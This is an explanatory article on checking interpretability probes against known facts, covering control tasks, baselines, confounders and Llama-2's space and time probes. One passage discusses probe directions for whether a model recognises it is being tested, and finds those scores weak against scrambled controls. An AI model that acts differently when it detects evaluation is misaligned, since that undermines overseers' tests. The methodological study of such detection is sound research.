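# Using Known Facts to Check What a Model's Internal Representations Mean

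## What the mapping claims and how facts are used to test it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what information a trained neural network computes from an input and how that information shapes the output. Many of its findings are mappings, or claims that some part of a network's internal state stands for a human concept. Researchers have made such claims about the latitude of cities, the truth of sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the state of a game board. The usual evidence for a mapping is that it agrees with known facts. For example, to test whether a network represents the latitude of cities at a certain point in its computation, a researcher takes readings at that point and compares them with the cities' known latitudes. Fact-consistency is how closely the readings match the known answers.

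### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". At every layer, the list for "in" receives information from the lists for the earlier words and then goes through a small neural network. After the last layer, the model uses the list for "in" to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. In the transformer design behind today's chatbots, each layer adds its result to the existing list instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain available in later ones.

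An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one input. In Meta's Llama-2 language models, this list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on the model's size. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper. A direction is a vector in that space, an arrow that stays the same for every input. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, projecting the activation (3, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, which measures how far the activation lies along the arrow.

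A single activation has sizeable projections on many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that lies far along directions for "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn". A typical mapping assigns a concept to one direction, so that the further an activation lies along it, the further north the city is, or the more likely the sentence is to be true.

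### Why researchers look for directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that concepts correspond to directions. Its best-known early support came from word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that a network learns for each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", so roughly the same direction leads from each female word to its male counterpart. The pattern is less consistent than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

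Limited storage is another reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a single entry of an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that networks encode more concepts than they have entries, so concepts have to share entries and lie along directions that span several entries. The model's last step provides a further argument. It compares the final activation with a stored vector for every token, using the same multiply-and-add operation as a projection, and theoretical work has shown that training a model with this step encourages directions to form in the final layer. However, experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, which the theory does not cover, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

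The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, has failed because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always exclude a concept that fails. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim should name one model, one layer, one concept and one set of inputs. This seems right, but it means each mapping needs its own evidence, since success with sentiment in one model does little to support a claim about truth in another.

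### From labelled facts to a direction

Researchers usually get that evidence by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts a labelled property from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so its weights define a direction in activation space. The standard procedure has four steps.

1. Collect facts with known answers, such as city names with their latitudes or statements with the label "true" or "false".
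2. Run each one through the network and save the activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of the name or sentence.
3. Put some of the facts aside and fit the probe on the rest.
4. Apply the probe to the held-out facts, which played no part in the fitting, and compare its predictions with the known answers.

Logistic regression is the common method for yes-or-no properties. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation h plus a constant, w·h + b, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the known labels as probable as possible. Researchers then often interpret the weights w as the direction that represents the concept. For example, if a probe predicts whether a model's output will be in French, they treat its weights as the direction from English to French, an interpretation that *I Predict Therefore I Am*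 (2025) describes.

For numerical properties the usual choice is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, stack their activations into a table A and the known coordinates or dates into a table Y, and look for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training facts by using patterns that don't hold for other facts. The formula has an exact solution, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, so fitting the probe takes a single calculation.

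The difference of class means is an even simpler method. It averages the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones, then takes the direction from the false average to the true average. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prefer this method to logistic regression for finding a concept's direction. Their reason is that if the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not at right angles, logistic regression will tilt its weights away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the other feature. This may help classify the statements, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction.

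*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to the activation when a text mentions a cat and (1, 1) when the text is happy. Projecting on (1, 0) gives a false alarm for happy texts without cats, while projecting on (1, −1) gives 1 for cats and 0 for happiness. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would add two units of cat and subtract one of happiness. "The cat direction" can therefore mean either the vector the network adds or the vector that reads the feature out, and a good score is evidence only for the second.

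### Scores: AUC and R²

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, depends on the cutoff chosen between yes and no. AUC needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that guessed at random would get 0.5 on average. Reversing the probe's direction would give 1/6, and an AUC of 0 means the ranking is perfect but reversed.

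R² measures how well a probe predicts numerical facts. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. Take four cities at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40. Guessing the mean, 25, gives squared errors of 225, 25, 25 and 225, which total 500. A probe that predicts 12, 18, 33 and 39 has squared errors of 4, 4, 9 and 1, which total 18, so its R² is 1 − 18/500 = 0.964. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean. On held-out facts, R² can also fall below 0 if the predictions are worse than guessing the mean.

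A high R² is easier to reach than it looks. A probe that could only tell southern cities from northern ones, and predicted 15 for both southern cities and 35 for both northern ones, would have a squared error of 100 and an R² of 0.8.

### Two directions, one perfect score

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) discusses probes for a restaurant review's sentiment towards the service. Sentiment towards the food is a different property, but the two may be correlated. The invented example below shows what can go wrong. Each activation has two entries, and the researcher has service labels for six reviews.

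| Review | Activation | Service | Projection on (1, 0) | Projection on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | good | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | good | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | good | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | (−1, −2) | bad | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | (−2, −3) | bad | −2 | −3 |
| 6 | (−3, −1) | bad | −3 | −1 |
| 7 | (2, −2) | no label | 2 | −2 |

Both directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), classify the six labelled reviews perfectly, with positive scores for good service, negative scores for bad, and an AUC of 1. They disagree on the seventh. Suppose the network represents service along the first axis and food along the second, and the seventh review praises the waiter but complains about the soup. Then (1, 0) is right and (0, 1) is wrong, but the researcher could not have learned this from the first six reviews. The difference of class means does not resolve the disagreement either, because the two averages are (2,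 2) and (−2, −2), which gives the direction (4, 4), and the seventh review's projection onto it is exactly 0.

Food sentiment is a confounder here, a different property that correlates with the target in the data, so a probe may read it instead. Testing on held-out reviews does not help, because they come from the same restaurants and have the same overlap. Both directions would still score perfectly on six hundred more reviews like those in rows 1 to 6, but one label for row 7 would tell them apart. *Decodability Is Not Validity* borrows the general requirement from measurement theory that the score should not depend on the other property when the target is held fixed.

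### What a good score may be taken to show

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) observes that researchers have taken good probe scores as signs of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these words. Researchers use such scores to support at least four different claims.

The weakest claim is that the property can be decoded, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. This claim can be wrong because the probe may have learned the answers itself, using little information from the network. A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's example, is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. One comparison is a baseline, such as the same probe trained on a network with random weights, whose activations also carry much recoverable information. Another is a control task, in which the probe is trained to predict random labels.

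A stronger claim is that the network represents this property and not a correlate of it. This claim fails when the probe detects a confounder instead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the word's identity, since most words belong to only one or a few categories.

Another claim is that the network uses the property to produce its output. This claim is wrong if the property is only a by-product of the computation. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model had answered wrong, 37 times the rate of chance. The information was present, but the model answered as if it were not. Testing whether the network uses a property requires an intervention, which means changing an activation during a run and checking whether the output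 changes as the mapping predicts.

The last claim is that the reading will hold on new kinds of input. This claim is false if the direction is linked to the concept only in data like the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency and tested them on texts from a different source. Performance fell by 37.9%, and the probes' average lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 on the study's measure of agreement.

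Some of these claims can be true of a mapping while others are false, so we need to ask which ones gain support when the mapping agrees with more facts. Extra held-out facts make the estimate of decodability more precise. Whether they support the other three claims depends largely on which facts they are, and researchers can't choose them freely. Herrmann and Levinstein note that testing a truth direction requires statements that are settled and unambiguous. In any such collection, the true statements are also the ones that are both true and easy to verify online, and the ones that the scientific community accepts. These properties differ mostly on statements that have no agreed answer to check against.

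## Part-of-speech probes and control tasks

Much of the debate about how to interpret a probe's score focused on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Linguists have tagged large collections of text by hand, so there are many known facts to check a probe against. But a probe can match nearly all of these tags while the network contributes much less than the score suggests.

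### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit almost any set of answers, including random ones. There are 2^p ways to label p points yes or no. Cover's function counting theorem gives the exact number of these labellings for which a flat boundary separates the yes points from the no points. It assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line. The theorem is usually dated to 1965, but Cover (1964) had already proved a version of it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

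Let C(p, N) be the count when the boundary has to pass through the origin of an N-dimensional space, and add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points remains separable for at least one label of the new point. It remains separable for both labels if some boundary that fits the old points can pass exactly through the new one, because a tiny tilt then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this is the case for C(p, N − 1) labellings. Therefore C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1). A single point has two labellings, and applying the rule repeatedly from there gives

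C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

The constant b in a probe of the form w·h + b allows the probe's boundary to miss the origin. Appending a 1 to every activation turns b into one more weight, so N is d + 1 for activations with d entries.

On a sheet of paper, d is 2 and N is 3. For three points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points, it gives 14 of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a straight line can't separate are those that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label. For six points, the formula gives 32 of 64, or half.

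The smaller Llama-2 activations have 4,096 entries, so N is 4,097. A linear probe on them can fit every labelling of 4,097 points and exactly half of all labellings of 8,194. By the normal approximation that Orhan gives, the share of labellings it can fit falls sharply, from practically all at 7,400 points to practically none at 9,000.

Cover also considered whether such a fit determines the label of the next point. A new point is ambiguous if one boundary that fits the old labels puts it on the yes side and another puts it on the no side. When all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability of this is C(p, d)/C(p, d + 1), which is about 98% for 4,096 dimensions and 8,194 fitted points. A perfect fit to several thousand facts can therefore leave the answer to the next one almost entirely undetermined.

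Held-out facts are a much better test, since a probe that had fitted random labels would score at chance on them. But this holds only if the answers can't be copied from the training facts, and in part-of-speech tagging they often can. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, usually with the same tag, so a probe could do well on both by recognising each word and recalling its tag from training.

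### A task that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of this memorising a probe can do. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo computes a fixed vector for each word from its letters, and two more layers combine that vector with information from the surrounding words. The known facts came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They trained their probes on 39,832 of these sentences and tested them on others. Each probe received one word's activation at a time.

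They then built a control task from the same sentences. They assigned each distinct word, or word type, one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. The word kept that tag everywhere it occurred in training and testing. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb and "ran" as a plural noun. The inputs and possible answers are the same as in real tagging, but the correct answers have nothing to do with grammar.

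Knowing the random tag of "dog" does not help with the random tag of "cat", so there is no general rule to find. ELMo also had no access to these tags during its own training. The probe therefore has to work out from the activation which word it is looking at, and then recall the tag that it saw with that word. For a word that never occurred in the training sentences it can only guess, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang define

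selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity means the probe does well on real tags and badly on random ones. They compared a linear probe with a probe that has one hidden layer, an intermediate set of 1,000 numbers that lets the probe combine entries of the activation nonlinearly. The table gives their results, in per cent, for ELMo's first layer after the fixed word vectors.

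| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | rank 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two default probes score about the same on real tags. On random tags, the linear probe gets 71.2% right and the probe with a hidden layer gets 92.8%. Because the hidden-layer probe can memorise so many random tags, its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence of ELMo's knowledge of grammar. The linear probe is better, but it can also memorise many tags.

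Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, sets a random share of the numbers to zero during training so that the probe can't depend too heavily on any of them. It helped the linear probe but slightly lowered the selectivity of the probe with a hidden layer. Dropout is usually used to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorising words causes little of that gap here because the same words appear in the test.

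Restricting the probe to rank 10 worked much better. The probe then has to compress the activation into ten numbers before it chooses a tag. Ten numbers are enough for real tagging, where accuracy drops by at most 0.2 points, but they make it harder to memorize a long list of arbitrary word-tag pairs. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, and so did penalizing large weights, but only at some penalty strengths.

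The more flexible default probe was better than the linear one at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was the singular one. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the flexible probe separately detected a sign of plurality and a sign of being a name, then combined them. If they are right, the probe partly constructed the tag itself.

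Simple probes can also miss information that a representation contains. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In the control task, the correct answer was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last, according to a rule drawn at random for each word type. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate one had hidden layers. They concluded that the simple probe cannot access some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

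Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found more accurate tagging from the first layer than from the second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%). But its selectivity was lower there (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the fixed word vectors, so a probe can probably identify words more easily there and use them as a shortcut. This undermines the claim that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but it doesn't establish that the second layer does, because a probe that could have memorised the words may not have done so.

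### Untrained networks, information and code length

An older check replaces the network instead of the labels. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained the same kind of recurrent network on several tasks, such as translation and predicting the next word, and compared its activations with those of a network with random weights. When the probe was trained on all the tagged sentences, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one. With 1% of the sentences, the best trained network lost only about 2 points, but the untrained network fell behind every trained network and even behind the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag.

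Their explanation was that random weights scramble the input but preserve its information. The probe can recover the neighbouring words from the activation and, given enough examples, memorise which tags go with which combinations. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

The untrained baseline measures what the network's training contributed, which selectivity does not, but it can mislead when used alone. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained replacement for ELMo's layers. By accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. However, selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained layers, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained case.

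Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be kept weak. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but they can estimate it with a probe's average loss, which is −log of the probability the probe gives to the correct tag. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is never too low, so a better probe gives a closer one. On this view, there is no real distinction between a probe that has extracted the structure and one that has learned the task, and researchers should use the best probe they can find.

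To put the amount in context, they subtract the information that remains after a control function c has removed something from the activation. They call the difference the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

Pimentel and colleagues use a control, c, that replaces the activation with a fixed vector for the word, so the gain measures what context adds. If the word alone leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about its tag and the activation leaves 0.25, the gain is 0.05 bits. They tested BERT, a transformer model from Google, in eleven languages. For part-of-speech tags, BERT yielded a higher estimate than the control in only five languages. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, it did so in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, because most words are barely ambiguous.

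Processing a sentence can't add information about its part-of-speech tags, and it doesn't remove any if every sentence produces different activations. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself, and so would those of an untrained network that kept sentences distinct. Mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues use in their definition, is therefore the wrong quantity for finding out what a network has worked out. The relevant quantity is how easily a probe can extract the tags, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction".

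Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how few bits one person needs to send the tags to another when both have the activations. In one version of the method, the sender transmits a first batch of tags without using a probe. Both people then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, and so on. Sending a tag takes −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the probe gave that tag, so confident correct predictions shorten the message.

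Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally likely values, and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each right label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. On a second network's activations, the probe gives the right label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 labels and 0.9 for the last 500, so the total is about 471 bits. The final accuracy could be the same for both networks, but the second code is about twice as long because the probe needed more examples. Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the data measured one point on this learning curve, while the code length sums over the whole curve. Voita and Titov report that this measure is more stable than standard probe scores and needs no manual search for settings.

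### When activations help with random labels

The argument for control tasks assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption fails. They placed 200 trainable vectors in front of the input of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained them so that GPT-2 itself, rather than a separate classifier, would produce the right tag. This method scored 94.28% on real tags, but only 13.14% on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, barely above the 12.58% for always choosing the most common tag. By this baseline, the method learned very little by itself.

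On the control task, however, the prompting method reached 74.48%. Its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods, at 19.80, compared with 24.43 for a probe with a hidden layer and 40.81 for a linear probe. To find out why the two checks disagreed, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random network. Accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompting method, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe. A probe's own capacity can't explain these drops, since only the network had changed.

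The likely reason is that the random tags depend on the word, and a trained network's activations can make the word easy to identify. A probe can then memorize the tag for each word, even though the activations don't contain the tags. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and it works best for choosing between probes on the same activations, as in the first table. A difference in selectivity between two layers or two networks may only mean that one of them makes words easier for the probe to identify. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the difference between ELMo's layers, but it makes selectivity a poor way to rank layers by how well they represent grammar.

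### How a confounder passes the control

A probe can have high selectivity even when the activations don't encode the target property itself, so Barez and colleagues go too far in taking high selectivity as an indication that the property is encoded. Suppose a network has a direction for whether a word ends in "s" but none for whether a noun is plural. A researcher trains a probe to detect plurality, and it ends up using the spelling direction.

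| Noun | Ends in "s" | Plural | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | yes | yes | A |
| trees | yes | yes | B |
| cups | yes | yes | B |
| plates | yes | yes | A |
| dog | no | no | B |
| tree | no | no | A |
| cup | no | no | A |
| plate | no | no | B |

The probe classifies all eight words correctly with the real labels but at most four with the random labels, because each spelling group contains two As and two Bs. Its selectivity is high, at 50 points, even though the mapping from this direction to plurality is wrong. Testing "children" and "bus" would reveal the error, since the probe would classify the first as singular and the second as plural.

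The control fails here because random labels depend only on a word's identity, so they are as unrelated to its spelling as to whether it is plural. Subtracting the control score removes the advantage of a probe that memorises words, since that probe does well on both tasks, but not the advantage of a probe that reads a confounder such as spelling, which does well only on the real task. Restricting the probe doesn't solve this, because it needs only one weight to read the spelling direction. Barez and colleagues warn elsewhere in their survey that a part-of-speech probe may be responding to word frequency.

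### Controls that keep one confounder in place

If researchers know which confounder to suspect, they can build a control that preserves it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the activation at each reasoning step into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether that answer was correct. They used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activation. On held-out questions from 25 tasks, the probe's average AUC was 0.84 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

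The suspected confounder was position, because activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance just by detecting how far into the text an activation came from. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and it measures how well the probe can memorise labels by position.

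In another control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real outcomes among the activations at each position. This keeps the success rate at each position the same. If 30 of 100 activations at the tenth token are labeled as successes, 30 still are after the shuffle, but chance decides which ones. A probe that reads only position should therefore do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Instead, the average AUC fell to 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, and the real probe did better than its shuffled control in all 50 combinations of model and task. Position therefore accounts for only a small part of the result. The shuffle doesn't rule out properties that vary among activations at the same position, such as how easy the question was.

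Some directions need a different kind of control because researchers do not fit them to the facts used for scoring. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference between the class means for prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that read like ordinary use. Researchers then apply it to a separate set of 400 labelled texts and usually score it by the largest |AUC − 0.5| across all layers.

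This score is misleadingly high even for a useless direction. The absolute value counts a reversed ranking as a success, and taking the maximum picks out the luckiest of 24 or more layers. The fair comparison is therefore the score that a meaningless direction gets from the same procedure, and not zero. Noël made such directions by scrambling the labels used to build them. For a published direction based on 204 pairs of prompts, with activations aᵢ and bᵢ, the scrambled version is

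d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where n is 204 and each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The prompts and all later steps stay the same, but the direction no longer has a consistent meaning. A second control used random vectors instead, with neighbouring layers made as similar to each other as they are for the real directions. These vectors still lost their similarity faster over longer distances, which gave the maximum more independent chances to find a high value. On Noël's own directions, this control set a higher bar than scrambled labels did, so Noël treated scrambled labels as the main test, to avoid dismissing a direction too easily.

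Across four models and two prompt formats, Noël found that the scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while scrambled directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. This may be partly because the scoring texts labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions, while the others were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.993, and almost any direction that responds to format will separate them to some extent. The scores are therefore weak evidence that models represent being tested, although they may still do so.

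The wording of the prompts used to build the direction also mattered more than the number of texts used to score it. Noël built 36 directions from different wordings and correlated the score with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. With the evaluation wording fixed, changing the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël then estimated a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far differences in score reflect stable differences between models. The coefficient was 0.018 with one wording. Unlimited labelled texts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

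## Cities and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on Llama-2's internal representations of place names and the names of historical figures, and the probes accurately predicted held-out coordinates and dates. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe can do well on new sentences by recalling the tags of words it saw in training. A probe can't do this with place names because each place appears only once in the data, so memorising the latitude of Lagos doesn't help it predict the latitude of Lima. However, the held-out places were in the same countries as the training places, and a probe can get most of this accuracy by identifying the country.

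### A map read from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They also collected four smaller sets, covering places in the United States, places in New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They kept only world places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, so that their names were likely to appear in the model's training text. They then fitted ridge probes to Llama-2's activations at the last token of each name, to predict either latitude and longitude or a date.

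They also trained nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of 256 units. The table gives R² on held-out names for three sizes of Llama-2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations from 60% of the way through the layers.

| Model | Probe | World places | Historical figures | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | linear | 0.881 | 0.785 | 0.219 |
| 7B | hidden layer | 0.897 | 0.775 | 0.204 |
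| 13B | linear | 0.896 | 0.804 | 0.237 |
| 13B | hidden layer | 0.916 | 0.818 | 0.230 |
| 70B | linear | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.359 |
| 70B | hidden layer | 0.926 | 0.839 | 0.312 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised R² by at most 0.02, and sometimes lowered it. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that Llama-2 represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. R² rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered R².

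Gurnee and Tegmark saw a possible flaw in this evidence, because a probe could produce a rough map even if Llama-2 represented only which country each place is in. The model might have a separate direction for each country that registers whether a place is in it. A probe could weight each direction by the country's latitude and add them up, which would give every place the latitude of its country's centre. The probe would then have learned where the countries are from its labels.

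To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the result by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction is. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones 0. For the 70B model, leaving out a country raised the error on its places from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.115 to 0.119), but leaving out a borough of New York City raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance.

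The probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They also acknowledged that the model might have features for whether a place belongs to some area that doesn't follow national borders, which would let a probe roughly locate a country it wasn't trained on. In another check, they left out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, and the 70B model's average error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147.

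Their most direct evidence that the model uses such information came from single neurons, units inside a layer that each compute one number. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. In the 7B model, they fixed the value of one neuron that correlated with release dates and gave the model prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the fixed value changed the decade the model predicted. When they set a different neuron to zero, the next word was "Europe" in many of the cases where the model's predictions worsened most. These experiments support a causal role for a few neurons, but they don't test whether the model uses the coordinates that the probes recover.

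Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "rich spatiotemporal representations of the real world" and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They use "world model" to mean a compact internal model of whatever produced the training data, as opposed to a huge collection of superficial statistics. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating how well a probe can do with the statistics alone.

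### Static word vectors

Static word vectors provide such an estimate. They don't depend on context, so "Paris" has the same vector whether the text is about France or Texas. Word2Vec and GloVe, two common methods, learn these vectors only from how often words occur near each other.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe what such methods learn. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of each word. The methods approximately encode

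log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

If two words have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, they would occur together by chance with probability 0.000002. If they actually occur together with probability 0.000008, that is four times as often as expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information is the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. With enough dimensions, projecting one word's vector onto the other's gives roughly this number.

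Karkada and colleagues show why a linear probe can find coordinates in such vectors. They prove that if how often two places occur together depends only on the distance between them, the main components of the vectors vary like waves across the map. The longest waves separate one end of the map from the other, and shorter ones add detail. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate latitude, just as it can for the years of history. The pattern also appears in large language models, and it doesn't depend on a small set of sentences. The vectors for the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. This is because many other words also vary with the time of year.

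Earlier work had given some evidence that static vectors could compete with language models on geography. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to locate 3,527 cities from Word2Vec vectors and from five language models. They compared each probe's average error with that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, the error was 50% lower for Word2Vec and between 36% and 56% lower for the language models. With a hidden layer, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, at 67%. The average errors were still between 2,500 and 5,000 km, so the probes could get the continent right but not the city. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed these modest results to the small size of the models, the largest of which had about 345 million parameters.

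### The same names without a language model

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the comparison on the names Gurnee and Tegmark released, using the same training and test split. The simplest baseline represents each name by the average of its words' static vectors, so the vector for "Los Angeles" is halfway between those for "Los" and "Angeles". Linear probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.47 to 0.59 for latitude and longitude and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.88 and 0.79 for Llama-2-7B.

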